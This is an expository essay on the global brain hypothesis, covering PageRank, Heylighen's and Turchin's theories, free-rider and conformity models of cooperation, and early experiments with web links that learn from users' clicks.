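# The global brain and the distributed singularity: humanity and its machines as one information-processing system

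## What the global brain hypothesis claims

The global brain hypothesis holds that the world's people, their computers and the links between them are becoming one system that processes information much as a brain does, with no part in charge. The idea goes back to nineteenth-century comparisons of society with a living body. Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, developed most of its present form from the 1990s on. He also predicted that the network will become far more intelligent than any human being and that people will be better off as a result.

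### A question and its answer

In the mid-1990s, search engines looked for pages containing the right keywords, and much of what they returned was junk. In 1998, the Stanford computer scientists Brin and Page described a prototype called Google in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*. They reported that in November 1997 only one of the four leading commercial engines listed its own home page among the top ten results when a user searched for it by name. Their remedy was to use judgments that people had already made by linking to pages, since someone who links to a page has usually decided that it is worth a visit.

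Their method, PageRank, gives every page A a score:

$$PR(A) = (1-d) + d\left(\frac{PR(T_1)}{C(T_1)} + \dots + \frac{PR(T_n)}{C(T_n)}\right)$$

Here T₁ to Tₙ are the pages that link to A, C(T) is the number of links on page T, and d is a constant, usually 0.85. A page with a score of 10 and five outgoing links adds 0.85 × 10 / 5 = 1.7 to the score of each page it links to, while a page with a score of 1 and fifty links adds only 0.017. Since every score depends on other scores, the computer starts from a guess and recalculates until the scores stop changing much. Brin and Page also describe the result as the behaviour of a "random surfer" who keeps clicking on links but occasionally gets bored and jumps to a random page. The more often the surfer lands on a page, the higher its score. Their text describes d as the chance that the surfer gets bored, but in the formula it is the chance that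 the surfer keeps clicking. They had mapped 518 million links, and a medium-size workstation could rank 26 million pages in a few hours.

Several people and a machine together worked out the answer about the pear trees. Gardeners wrote the pages, and strangers judged them by linking to them, without knowing that anyone would ask this question. The workstation only did arithmetic on those judgments, and without the people who made the links it would have had nothing to work on. The person who asked framed the question, read the results and decided what to cut. But the system did have a centre of a kind, because one program on one machine added up the judgments, and the program's owners chose the rules. Heylighen recognized this difficulty in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Global Brain FAQ* (2000), where he writes that a huge central database of links and objects "would fit poorly with the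 distributed, self-organizing nature" of the idea.

Google still lists PageRank among its core ranking systems, now alongside several AI systems that match the concepts in a query to those on a page. Above the ranked list, Google often shows an AI-written answer, so a model does the reading and summarizing that the searcher used to do. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), reports in *I/O 2026* that these answers, called AI Overviews, have more than 2.5 billion monthly users, and that AI Mode, a conversational form of search, has more than one billion. AI Mode still accounts for a small share of searches, 6.8% in October according to data from the analytics firm Similarweb, reported in *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* (Goodwin, 2026). Other people's pages still supply the material, but more of the work now happens inside one company's system, which fits poorly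 with a theory of intelligence without a centre.

### The definition and its vocabulary

*The Global Brain as a model of the future information society* (Heylighen and Lenartowicz, 2017) gives the most compact definition of the global brain, "the distributed intelligence emerging from all human and technological agents" as they interact via the Internet. It also gives the global brain the role of a nervous system for the "social superorganism". Heylighen elsewhere defines it at greater length as the "self-organizing, adaptive network" of all people together with the technologies that connect them.

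The network in the longer definition plainly exists, but whether an intelligence emerges from it is disputed, so a reader can accept that definition without accepting the shorter one. In the FAQ, Heylighen also uses the term ambiguously, in a narrow sense for algorithms that make the web more intelligent and in a wide sense for the whole human community interacting through the Internet.

In these definitions, *emergence* means that a whole has a property that none of its parts has. For example, a traffic jam can move backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards. *Self-organization* means that order arises from local interactions, without a central controller. Internet traffic works roughly this way. When a node fails, the machines around it pass the data along whatever route remains open.

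A *superorganism* is an organism whose components are organisms. The standard example is an ant colony, which finds food and defends its nest although no ant has a view of the whole colony. Heylighen extends the term to global society, which he describes as having a metabolism as well as a nervous system. In this metabolism, industry takes in ores, water and oil, turns them into goods, moves the goods to where people need them, and recycles or excretes the waste.

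*Distributed cognition* is thinking and problem-solving spread across several people, tools and records. On a ship without satellite navigation, two sailors take bearings on landmarks, a third writes them down, and a fourth draws the lines on a chart. The ship's position is where the lines cross, so the answer comes from the four sailors and the chart together.

*Stigmergy* is coordination through traces left in a shared medium, which prompt further work by others. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay* (2026) attributes the concept to the French zoologist Grassé, who introduced it in 1959 to explain how termites build. A termite drops a pellet laced with a chemical signal, the signal leads termites to add more pellets, and a structure forms without a plan. In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* (2007), Heylighen makes stigmergy central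 to his theory and distinguishes two forms. In quantitative stigmergy, the traces rank existing options, as ant trails and the links used by PageRank do. In qualitative stigmergy, the traces make something new possible. His example is Wikipedia, where one person's half-finished article prompts another to correct it, though the two may never communicate.

### Four claims

Writing on the global brain often merges four claims: that the network processes information as one system, that it is becoming more intelligent than any person or organization, that it will go through an abrupt transition, and that the result will be good for people. Each could be true while the others are false, and each needs different evidence.

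Humanity and its machines would look more like one system if a problem that arose in one place were worked on with knowledge held in many others, and the result changed what people did elsewhere. Cutting the links should then make the result worse, and by more than the loss of the people cut off would explain. Connection alone is not enough, since the telephone network joined billions of people and hardly anyone believed that it could think. The FAQ gives the example of a new virus, which prompts millions of people to search for information and discuss what to do. This shows that activity spreads, but rumours spread too, so one would also have to show that the spreading improves the response. The claim that there is only one such system needs separate evidence, because countries could build separate networks. Heylighen thinks a lasting split very unlikely, because the less successful bloc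 would come under growing pressure to open up to the other. This prediction can be tested by measuring the flow of information across borders.

Testing the claim about intelligence requires comparing the network with the best individual and the best organization on the same problems, with comparable resources. Heylighen argued in 2007 that Google and Wikipedia already let people draw on an intelligence far greater than any one person's. This is surely right about breadth of knowledge, since nobody could write Wikipedia alone. But a good library also holds more than any reader knows, and breadth is only one part of intelligence. The FAQ also cites a simulation by N. Johnson in which groups found better solutions the more their members' approaches differed. This supports the idea that diversity helps groups solve problems, but leaves open whether the Internet makes good use of the diversity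 it contains. If one laboratory or AI model does as well by itself as the whole network, the credit belongs to that component rather than to the network.

For the long run, Heylighen goes further and forecasts *superintelligence*, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all fields. Such an intellect would outdo the best mathematicians, surgeons and diplomats at their own work, not just beat every grandmaster at chess. Heylighen (2013), in *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence*, expects an intelligence beyond the human kind to arise across all people and artifacts together, rather than in a single AI system.

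The claim of an abrupt transition borrows the word *singularity* from mathematics, where it can mean a point at which a function becomes infinite. In this literature it means a change in technology and intelligence so abrupt that earlier trends no longer predict what follows. The usual example is one that the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge proposed, an AI able to create a still more intelligent one, and so on. The mathematical version rests on the difference between two kinds of growth. A quantity that grows exponentially doubles at fixed intervals and stays finite at every date. If growth is proportional to the square of the quantity, dx/dt = kx², the solution is

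$$x(t) = \frac{1}{k\,(t^* - t)}$$

so that each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and x becomes infinite at the finite date t*. This is hyperbolic growth, and Heylighen suspects that technological innovation follows it.

Good evidence for this would be a long data series for some measure of innovation, with doubling times that keep shrinking up to the present. Even that would not be enough, because such trends can end. World population followed a hyperbola closely for centuries, then departed from it in the early 1960s. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the claim also needs an account of what we would observe instead. Heylighen proposes a metasystem transition, in which separate systems are integrated under a new, higher level of control. This would be a distributed singularity, taking place across the network of people and machines rather than inside one AI system. The theorist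 Cadell Last later titled a book *Global Brain Singularity* (2020). However, an abrupt transition does not require a global brain, since Vinge's self-improving AI would bring one about from a single machine.

The last claim is that people will benefit. Heylighen concedes that many dangers lie on the way but still calls his scenario "fundamentally optimistic". His *The Global Superorganism* (2007) argues, against the fear of a totalitarian hive, that the model points towards more freedom and diversity. The FAQ's reason is that a collective whose members all thought alike would be no smarter than one of them. This shows that a clever network needs diverse members, but not that it benefits them. To show that it does, one would need measures of health, income, freedom and life satisfaction, broken down by who gains and who loses, and some way to separate the network's effect from everything else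 that changed in the same years.

Peters (2019), in *Wiring the global brain*, finds the global brain theory attractive but incomplete, because it leaves out who owns the undersea cables that carry Internet traffic. He cites an estimate that Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon used over half of all international bandwidth, and he expects the owners of the cables to govern the Internet. If he is right, the network could be highly intelligent and still serve its owners' goals.

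### Brain, market, encyclopaedia, ecosystem

People who use the term "global brain" differ on how literally to take the word "brain". *Global Brain and the Future Information Society*, from CLEA, the Brussels research centre that houses the Global Brain Institute, calls the idea a "guiding metaphor". Heylighen went further in 2007, writing that the mechanisms behind distributed intelligence on the web are "virtually identical" to those of the human brain. He also stresses that the brain has no central controller, but markets and ecosystems have none either, so this feature cannot by itself justify the word.

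A brain also learns by changing its connections with use. When two neurons fire in close succession, the link between them grows stronger. Activity spreads from one concept to related ones, which lets a person combine ideas that they have never combined before. According to the influential global workspace theory, specialized regions also put their results in a common working memory, where other regions can use them. All of these processes serve one body, and every neuron depends on that body's survival.

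A market also moves information over long distances. Drought in Brazil raises the price of coffee, and people in Oslo buy less of it without having heard of the drought. This partly meets the test for a single system. But a price is one number and leaves out the reasons behind it. A market makes no plans, and its buyers and sellers want different things from the same trade. Heylighen compares the global brain to a market, rather than a brain, when he explains who controls it and whose goals it will have. He writes in the FAQ that demand is a word for "what the public collectively desires". This is too generous, since people without money add nothing to demand, however much they desire. The comparison also suggests that the global brain would share the faults of markets, which he says include booms and busts, inequality and pollution.

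An encyclopaedia stores what people know and returns it on request. A printed one stays the same however often people read it. The FAQ places the web of 2000 close to this end of the scale, describing it as a huge associative memory that could not yet learn or think. Wikipedia is harder to place because the text and its editors together do learn, in that errors tend to disappear and gaps tend to fill, but acting on what it contains is still up to each reader.

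Organisms in an ecosystem adjust to one another through what they eat and the surroundings they share. When hares multiply, so do lynxes, and then the hares decline. Over generations, natural selection builds information about the environment into each species. But an ecosystem has no organ for carrying signals, and the lynx and the hare share no purpose. Heylighen suggests that Gaia, the whole Earth considered as a living organism, is perhaps about as intelligent as a bacterium.

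The search engine from the start of this section has some features of each. Its rankings shift as people add links, a little as connections do in a brain. Like an encyclopaedia, it gives information only when someone consults it. And like traders in a market, the people who supply its links have their own aims, some of which conflict with those of the person searching. Brin and Page noted that numerous companies already specialized in manipulating search engines for profit. Neurons, by contrast, do not gain by misleading the rest of the brain.

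## From the social organism to the metasystem transition, 1876 to 1995

The idea that people might together form one body or one mind is much older than computers. Heylighen's *Conceptions of a Global Brain* sorts its history into three traditions. Some writers compared society with an organism, others wanted to gather all human knowledge into one system, and others expected a higher consciousness to emerge from humanity as a whole. Heylighen criticizes all three for saying little about how competing individuals could come to work as a unit. From the 1970s on, a few authors tried to explain this using evolutionary theory and cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

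### Three older traditions

The British philosopher Herbert Spencer based his *Principles of Sociology* (1876–1896) on the postulate that society is an organism. Societies and organisms both become more complex as they grow, and both far outlive their parts. Their parts also come to depend on one another, so that a city's bakers need its millers much as the lungs need the heart. But Spencer also recognized a difference in where feeling resides. In the higher animals, one part of the body becomes an organ of feeling and thought while other parts become insensitive, whereas the members of a society are separate beings who all feel, with no organ to feel for them. He concluded that a society exists for the good of its members, not the members for the good of society.

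Heylighen thinks Spencer failed to find anything like a brain in society because he had no concept of a global information network. This is a reasonable explanation where thinking is concerned, since a network can bring scattered knowledge together, but it is a weaker answer to the point about feeling. Cables carry messages between people, and as far as anyone can tell only the people feel anything, though philosophers dispute whether a society could itself be conscious.

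The comparison of society to an organism also had an awkward political history. In the Roman story, the consul Menenius Agrippa calmed the rebellious plebeians by telling them that if the hands rebel against the other organs, they destroy the whole body. Marxists later objected that the comparison hides class conflict, and free-market economists disliked the idea of people as cells of a collective.

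In 1935 the Belgian bibliographer Paul Otlet imagined machinery that would record everything in the world as it happened, so that anyone could read a chosen passage from an armchair, enlarged on a personal screen. Three years later the novelist H. G. Wells proposed a "world brain", a permanent encyclopaedia that a large staff would keep up to date and everyone could consult. Much of what they described now exists. Wells also thought that a shared encyclopaedia would lead to world peace by giving people a common understanding and purpose. This was much too hopeful, because countries that agree on the facts can still have conflicting interests, as when two of them want the water from the same river.

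Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French palaeontologist and Jesuit priest, held that consciousness increases with complexity, above all with the number of connections between parts, and that the human brain is therefore the most conscious thing biology has produced so far. He saw a further layer forming around the Earth, the *noosphere*, made up of human thought and communication, and he expected it to close into a single "thinking envelope" in which humanity would find spiritual union. The Vatican suppressed these views, and his major works came out only after his death in 1955. They describe a direction and an end point but no process for reaching it. The British physicist Peter Russell updated Teilhard's vision in 1982 and named it the "global brain". He hoped that meditation and similar techniques would help people everywhere work together.

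### Ten billion units

According to *The Global Brain as an Emergent Structure from the Worldwide Computing Network* (Mayer-Kress and Barczys, 1995), Russell also argued that several times in evolution, a new level of organization has appeared when a system reached about ten billion tightly but flexibly coupled units. A simple cell such as the bacterium *E. coli* contains about that many atoms, and the human cortex about that many nerve cells. By this reasoning, the next level might not be far off, since the world had 5.7 billion people in 1994 and its population was growing.

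Mayer-Kress and Barczys counted both people and computers as units. They argued that the network needed many units, enough connections per unit, connections of the right kind, and enough activity. When they timed data packets on the Internet of the day, round trips took about 70 milliseconds between Urbana and Berkeley, 300 to Germany and 500 to Japan. They expected the global delay to fall towards about 150 milliseconds, the limit they derived from the speed of light. They thought that once delays were like those within a brain, it would no longer matter where a program ran or where its data were.

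Heylighen replies that the brain has 100 billion neurons rather than ten billion, so that humanity is nowhere near the mark. This is not quite the right objection. Newer counts give about 86 billion neurons for the whole brain, but Mayer-Kress and Barczys were talking about the cortex, which has about 16 billion. With about 8.3 billion people alive, humanity is halfway to a cortex, and still within the tolerance that they allowed themselves. (It may never get the rest of the way. The United Nations expects the population to peak at a little over ten billion in the 2080s.)

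There is no sign of a threshold at ten billion or any other number, and Russell's two cases look like a pattern mainly because he picked cases that fit. *E. coli* has closer to 100 billion atoms, counting its water. The adult roundworm *C. elegans* is a complete organism with about a thousand cells, while a human body has some thirty trillion. Even within the brain, the number of neurons is a poor guide to what they do together. Most of them, about 69 billion, are in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, yet the few people born without a cerebellum can usually still talk and reason, if with difficulty.

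The argument also lacks a mechanism. The atoms in a bacterium work together because billions of years of natural selection shaped the molecules they belong to, and the neurons in a cortex work together because they share the genes and the fate of one body. Nothing comparable happens when the ten-billionth person is born. Mayer-Kress and Barczys added extra conditions, but these do not help much because Mayer-Kress and Barczys gave no values for them. They wrote that higher capabilities emerge once a system is "sufficiently complex", so if nothing emerges, one can always say that the system was not yet complex enough.

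### Turchin's metasystem transition

Valentin Turchin, a Soviet computer scientist, proposed a mechanism in *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977). A Soviet publisher had accepted the book but dropped it after Turchin defended the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov and lost his job, so it came out in New York instead. Its title echoes Teilhard's *The Phenomenon of Man*, but Turchin relied on Darwinian trial and error rather than a spiritual goal, and he looked for the points at which trial and error had produced something new.

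Turchin called these points metasystem transitions. In Principia Cybernetica's *The Metasystem Transition*, he and the systems scientist Cliff Joslyn define one roughly as follows. A system S that can exist on its own is copied, perhaps with variations. The copies are then united in a larger system S′, which also contains a new mechanism that controls what the copies do and how many of them there are. S′ is a metasystem with respect to S, and its creation is the transition.

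The standard example of a metasystem transition is the origin of multicellular life. It begins with a single cell that feeds, moves and divides by itself. At some point the daughter cells stay together after dividing. *Volvox*, a green alga that forms balls up to a millimetre across, still lives like this, and each ball is the offspring of one cell. At first, little controls the cells beyond whatever holds them together. Later, chemical signals make a cell divide, stop dividing or turn into a particular type, and in animals hormones and nerves also control the cells.

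Once the cells are under control, they quickly increase in number and variety. Turchin called this the law of the branching growth of the penultimate level, meaning the level just below the new control. Principia Cybernetica's *Branching Growth of the Penultimate Level* argues that trial and error can only find a working combination when there are few parts to combine. Ten parts with two states each can be arranged in 1,024 ways, but a hundred can be arranged in about 10³⁰ ways, far too many to try. The first successful combination is therefore small. After that, the control mechanism can handle additional parts without a new search, and adding them is useful. More parts make better control more useful, which in turn makes it useful to add still more parts. Growth speeds up until the system settles at a new equilibrium.

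Turchin applied the scheme broadly. He described the history of the nervous system as a series of steps, each controlling the one before. Control of position is movement, control of movement is the simple reflex (a hydra pricked with a needle contracts into a ball), and several steps later, control of association is human thinking and control of thinking is culture. In *From Step to Step*, Turchin treats the history of technology in the same way. Early humans made tools to work on wood or hides, then tools to make better tools. He compares this to a child who is stuck on the bottom step of a giant staircase for years but, once tall enough to climb one step, can climb them all. Farming is also a metasystem transition, since it gave people control over the plants and animals they had previously only gathered and hunted. In *Human Metasystem Transition (HMST) Theory* (2015), Cadell Last counted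 three such transitions in human history.

This breadth is impressive but also a weakness. Conscripts becoming an army and the translation of Fortran into machine code both count as metasystem transitions, so the claim that society is going through one is not very informative until someone identifies the control involved. The psychologist William Powers denied that there was any. A thermostat has a goal, senses the temperature, compares the two and acts on the difference. Powers saw individuals who try to influence each other, but no society with a goal and perceptions of its own.

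Turchin expected people's nervous systems to exchange information directly one day, and he thought this would create new forms of consciousness above the individual. Having lived in a totalitarian state, he warned that his comparison of society with a multicellular organism could easily lead, in a crude form, to the idea of a fascist state. He insisted that integration must leave room for individual freedom and creativity.

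Principia Cybernetica's *The Future of Humanity*, by Heylighen and Joslyn, uses the theory to forecast the global brain. They argue that thinking is now "exploding" as the penultimate level does during a transition, and that a superhuman level of control is probably forming above it. But according to Turchin's law, the lower level multiplies because a control over it already exists. If the growth of knowledge follows this law, it should be possible to identify a new control over human thinking. If there is none, the growth needs another explanation, such as more scientists and cheaper storage.

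*Metasystem Transitions in Biology* (Sharov, 1998) points out another gap, stating that a metasystem transition succeeds only if cooperation between the components is stable in evolution, whether they are copies of one original or different from each other, as in symbiosis. A lichen, for example, is a partnership between an alga that makes food from air and light and a fungus that supplies what the alga cannot make. People and computers might form a partnership of that sort, but cooperation among people is harder because similar creatures want the same things.

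### The free-rider problem

In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry published *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, a more careful treatment of the events that interested Turchin. Separate genes joined into chromosomes, free-living bacteria became the mitochondria that supply our cells with energy, single cells became bodies, and solitary insects became colonies. In most of these cases, things that used to reproduce by themselves could afterwards reproduce only as part of the larger whole, just as a liver cell cannot leave the body and reproduce on its own.

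Such transitions are rare, even where the first steps are easy. *Selection of Organization at the Social Level* (Heylighen and Campbell, 1995) cites a count by the biologist Leo Buss. Of 23 groups of single-celled organisms, 17 have multicellular members, but only three (the plants, the fungi and the animals) have developed specialized cells in more than a handful of species. Living together is apparently easier for cells than giving up their own reproduction to become part of a root or a muscle.

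The obstacle is the free rider, a member of a group who benefits from cooperation without contributing to it. Economists study free riding with the public-goods game. Ten players have 10 units each, which they can keep or put in a common pot. The experimenter triples the pot and divides it equally among all ten, whether or not they gave anything. If everyone gives all their units, the pot grows from 100 to 300 and each player ends up with 30, compared with 10 if nobody gives.

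But consider one player's decision. Her 10 units become 30, which the ten players share, so she gets back 3 and loses 7. This is true whatever the others do. If the other nine give and she does not, the pot of 90 becomes 270, she receives 27 like everyone else, and she still has her own 10. She ends up with 37 and they end up with 27. In general, with n players and a pot that is multiplied by r, player i ends up with

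$$\pi_i = 10 - c_i + \frac{r}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} c_j$$

where c is what each player contributes. Giving benefits the group whenever r is greater than 1, but it benefits the giver only when r is greater than n. That is bad news for anything global. With a million players, a gift of 10 that triples in value brings the giver 0.00003.

Evolution makes matters worse, since those who do better leave more offspring, or more imitators. A group of cooperators is therefore always open to takeover from within. The obvious reply is that groups compete too, and that groups full of free riders will lose. This can work, as two groups of ten playing the same game show:

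| | Each contributor ends with | Each free rider ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Group with 8 contributors | 24 | 34 |
| Group with 2 contributors | 6 | 16 |

Free riders do better than contributors within each group. Yet across both groups, the average contributor ends with 20.4 and the average free rider with 19.6, because most contributors are in the group that earns more. If players reproduce in proportion to what they earn, contributors rise from 50% to 51% of the total, but their share falls from 80% to 74% in one group and from 20% to 9% in the other. Unless something keeps restoring the difference between the groups, free riders eventually replace contributors. This is why most evolutionary biologists at the time doubted that selection between groups could explain self-sacrifice.

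Ants avoid this problem because the workers are close relatives and mostly sterile. A worker that shirks gains nothing, since her genes reach the next generation mainly through the queen. The cells of a body are even more closely related, being copies of one fertilized egg, but Campbell (1991) points out that they still compete to divide and that further controls have to hold them in check. He adds that these controls have no central coordinator and consist of countless signals by which neighbouring cells stimulate or inhibit each other. This matters for the global brain because it shows that Turchin's "higher level of control" need not be a ruler. But selection acting on whole bodies keeps the cells' signals coordinated, and people are neither sterile like most worker ants nor genetically identical like the cells of a body.

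### Pressure to conform

Heylighen and Campbell proposed that shared belief could do for people what shared genes do for cells. They took the mechanism from Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who build mathematical models of cultural evolution. A child gets genes from two parents but can pick up beliefs from many people, and it is often sensible to adopt whatever most of them believe.

A simple version shows how strong this is. Suppose that each newcomer to a group asks three members at random and adopts the majority view. If a fraction p of the group holds a belief, then the fraction among the newcomers is

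$$p' = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

If 60% of a group hold a belief at the start and newcomers replace the whole group each round, the share rises to 65%, then 72%, 80%, 90% and 97%. In a group that starts at 40%, it drops to 3% in the same five rounds. Conformity makes the members of a group alike and groups different from one another, and it preserves this pattern even when a few people move between groups. The two groups in the table lacked this. With conformity, groups with cooperative beliefs can stay cooperative long enough to outcompete the others.

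In his later account, Heylighen says that a free rider is typically a minority of one, under very strong pressure to do as the rest do. He expects cooperation to extend to larger and larger groups as communication spreads around the globe. But a free rider is in the minority only where most people already cooperate. If only 40% of a group cooperates at the start, the same pressure pushes the cooperators to become free riders.

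The most damaging result here came from Boyd and Richerson themselves, who showed in 1992 that punishment can stabilize practically any behaviour, not just cooperation. In the game above, a fine of 8 for not contributing is enough, because keeping the money gains a player only 7. If the rule instead required everyone to throw 5 units on a fire, with the same fine for refusing, everyone would burn the 5 units to avoid losing 8, and all ten players would be poorer. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* gives food taboos, clothing customs and female genital cutting as examples of what punishment and reputation can maintain. *Interaction between games give rise to the evolution of moral norms* describes a model in which harmful norms evolve just as readily as beneficial ones, because the outcome depends on how much a norm burdens the individual, not on whether it benefits the group.

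Conformity and punishment explain why groups have norms, but the theory relies on competition between groups to explain why those norms should be good. Groups can compete without war or extinction, because people also copy more successful groups or move to them. But competition requires several groups with different norms, which is awkward for a theory of global integration, because better communication makes the world more like a single group with no rivals. Heylighen and Campbell recognized this problem. They doubted Turchin's prediction of a single world organization because they could find no "node of selection" at the level of the whole world, meaning no way for whole worlds to compete and for the badly organized ones to be eliminated. They also expected solidarity inside a group to go with hostility to outsiders, which they called clique selfishness. Humanity as a whole has no outsiders,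 so it lacks the external threat that is one of the most reliable ways of getting people to cooperate.

They did see some hope in the World Wide Web, then a few years old, because it might spread a beneficial belief around the world with little distortion. But a harmful belief can spread just as easily, and their mechanism included no way to distinguish the two.

Heylighen also makes an argument that does not rely on group selection: knowledge does not run out when people share it, and sharing it on the web often takes almost no effort or money. If a player gives up 2 units instead of 10 but her gift is still worth 30 to the group, she gets 3 back, a profit of 1. People who write or publish online may also gain a reputation and useful feedback. The argument holds for many things on the web, including the links that early search engines relied on. It does not hold for contributions that still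 take a lot of money or work, such as cutting emissions or checking other people's facts. Also, where honest contributions are easy to make, dishonest ones usually are too.

### Managers who help themselves

A further difficulty is that punishing takes time and invites revenge against the punisher, while everyone enjoys the cooperation that results. Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that people who cooperate but leave the punishing to others will exploit those who punish, which makes them free riders one level up. Their answer is again conformity. When nearly everyone cooperates, there is little punishing to do and shirking it saves very little, so even a weak tendency to copy the majority can keep people punishing. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, dispute that the problem is so serious and argue that modest punishment can bring about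 a good deal of cooperation.

The Australian evolutionary theorist John Stewart proposed a different solution in his book *Evolution's Arrow* (2000), which Heylighen summarizes. Suppose a warlord takes over a community simply to exploit it. He soon has rivals, and a poor and quarrelsome community will not help him fight them. So he starts to protect it from attack, settle its disputes and punish its free riders, all for his own benefit. Stewart thinks that anything that gains control of a group, whether a person, an institution or a shared culture, tends to become a good manager in this way. One attraction of the idea is that the punisher benefits from punishing, because the warlord collects taxes and loses revenue if he lets people cheat.

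In the game, each player ends up with 10 without cooperation and 30 with full cooperation. A manager who enforces contributions can therefore take almost 20 from every player and still leave them slightly better off than before. Self-interest gives him a reason to make the group productive, but not to share the gains. Rival managers might force him to leave the players more, if the players can switch to them. At the level of the whole world there would again be no rivals, so Stewart's mechanism is weakest for a global brain.

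Heylighen and Campbell discuss experiments from around 1950 with groups of five people. Each person held a few playing cards, and the group had to pick out the best poker hand among them. In some groups everyone could communicate with everyone else, in some the members could communicate only with their neighbours in a circle, and in some all messages went through one person, the hub. The groups with a hub did best, even when the hub was the least able member, and the circles did worst. Groups in which everyone could communicate with everyone else drifted towards using a hub as they played more rounds.

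A card task for five people is very different from world society, and Heylighen and Campbell did not claim that it was representative. Still, the result is a problem for the idea of a brain with no part in charge, because these groups organized themselves and developed a centre. Heylighen and Campbell suggest that a coordinator is so useful that a group can benefit even when the coordinator takes far more than a fair share. Their examples are the special shops for high officials in the Soviet Union and the pay of American chief executives, which they put at around 200 times that of the lowest-paid worker.

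Heylighen and Campbell thought that a complex society needs at least four kinds of control. People watch one another, hold themselves back because of what they believe, obey laws, and respond to prices. None of these is sufficient. Mutual watching works in a village but not among strangers, shared beliefs drift apart in large populations, lawyers find loopholes, and markets have booms and busts. The four also conflict, as when the market rewards what a person's religion forbids. Heylighen and Campbell therefore rejected both Powers's view that there is no control at the social level and Turchin's view that society is a superorganism. They wrote that people are "profoundly ambivalent" social animals, who cooperate and compete with the same neighbours.

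*Capturing the Superorganism* (2009), by the biologists Andy Gardner and Alan Grafen, later set a stricter standard. They concluded that it is mathematically legitimate to treat a group as a single agent, designed by natural selection to maximize the group's own success, only when there is no selection within the group. This requires that the members be clones or that something completely suppress competition among them. Competition between groups is not enough, even if it produces some cooperation. Many insect colonies would not meet this standard because their workers sometimes lay eggs of their own, and humanity is much further from meeting it.

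The global brain hypothesis does not require humanity to be a superorganism in Gardner and Grafen's sense, because a group can process information well without being one. Markets do so even though their participants mostly pursue their own interests. But if the global brain is not such a superorganism, ants and neurons are a poor guide to whether its members would share a goal or whether the whole would look after its parts. Heylighen reports the conclusion from evolutionary biology that humanity cannot "as yet" be viewed as a superorganism, although he had already used the word for global society in the title of his 2007 paper.

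## Designs for a web that learns from its users, 1995 to 2002

While Heylighen and Campbell were studying why people do not merge into a superorganism, Heylighen and Johan Bollen, a colleague in Brussels, were trying to build part of a superorganism's brain. In *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain*, Heylighen and Bollen (1996) thought that communication was one area where integration was moving fast. They compared web pages to neurons and hyperlinks to synapses, the connections between neurons.

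In 1996 the comparison between hyperlinks and synapses had an obvious gap, because synapses change with use, while a hyperlink stayed as the page's author had left it, however many people followed it. This also caused a practical problem. Bollen and Heylighen, in *A connectionist system to restructure hypertext networks into valid user models*, point out that a designer arranges a website according to one idea of the subject while visitors search it with another, and the less the two match, the harder it is to find anything. They proposed letting visitors' clicks rearrange the links.

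### Three rules for strengthening links

The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that synapses strengthen with use. In *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks*, Bollen and Heylighen (1996) turned this idea into rules for a website. Every possible link has a weight, but each page displays only its heaviest links. When a reader goes from page A to page B, the link from A to B gains 1 (the frequency rule) and the reverse link from B to A gains 0.3 (the symmetry rule). If the reader then goes on to page C, the shortcut from A to C gains 0.5 (the transitivity rule). Bollen and Heylighen call the values 0.5 and 0.3 largely arbitrary.

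Suppose the Pear page displays only its two heaviest links. One reader clicks from Pear to Blossom and then to Frost. A second reader also starts at Pear.

| Link | Start | After reader 1 (Pear → Blossom → Frost) | After reader 2 (Pear → Frost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pear → Blossom | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Pear → Chair | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Pear → Frost | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Blossom → Frost | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
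| Blossom → Pear | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Frost → Blossom | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Frost → Pear | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

At the start, Pear displays links to Blossom and Chair. The first reader's path moves Frost above Chair in Pear's ranking, so Pear now displays a link to Frost, although nobody has yet clicked from Pear to Frost. The second reader can therefore go straight to Frost, and that click makes it Pear's heaviest link.

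The frequency rule alone could only reorder links already on display. Transitivity and symmetry add new candidates, and readers decide which ones survive. Some will be bad. For example, a reader who goes from Cat to Mouse to Cheese strengthens a shortcut from Cat to Cheese, but if nobody uses it, better links will overtake it. The two rules can also work together. If Cat and Dog both link to Pet, clicks from Dog to Pet strengthen the link from Pet back to Dog. Once that link is on display, a reader can go from Cat to Pet to Dog, which starts a direct link from Cat to Dog.

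*Mining Associative Meanings from the Web* (Heylighen, 2001) proposed extending transitivity to longer paths, halving the reward for each extra step. A path of ten clicks connects eleven pages, so it could strengthen 55 links (Heylighen gives 53) instead of 19.

All these calculations use only the reader's recent path, so they need no central index. A weakness of the original rules is that weights never shrink. A link with 1,000 clicks stays ahead of a better, newer link until the newer one has collected about as many, so the web learns more slowly as it ages. Reducing every weight a little at regular intervals would help, much as an ant trail evaporates when ants stop using it.

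### An experiment with 150 words

Bollen and Heylighen tried the rules on a small web of words in 1995. They took the 150 most frequent nouns from a collection of English texts, gave each noun a page, and set the 22,500 possible links to small random weights. Then they invited people from newsgroups and mailing lists to browse. Each participant saw a word with ten others below it, clicked on the one most closely associated with it, and carried on from there, on average for about ten clicks. More than 600 people took part in each of two runs, and only the second run used the symmetry rule. (The paper's abstract gives several thousand participants, but 600 people making ten clicks each fits the 6,000 or so clicks in a run.)

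The page for "mind" started with "table", "order", "figure" and "party" at the top of its list. After 600 clicks across the whole network, the top two were "thought" and "idea", and they stayed there. Both networks were fairly well organized after about 2,500 clicks, or one click for every nine possible links. At least six of the 20 strongest links in the second run got their first weight from transitivity and symmetry, before anyone had clicked on them.

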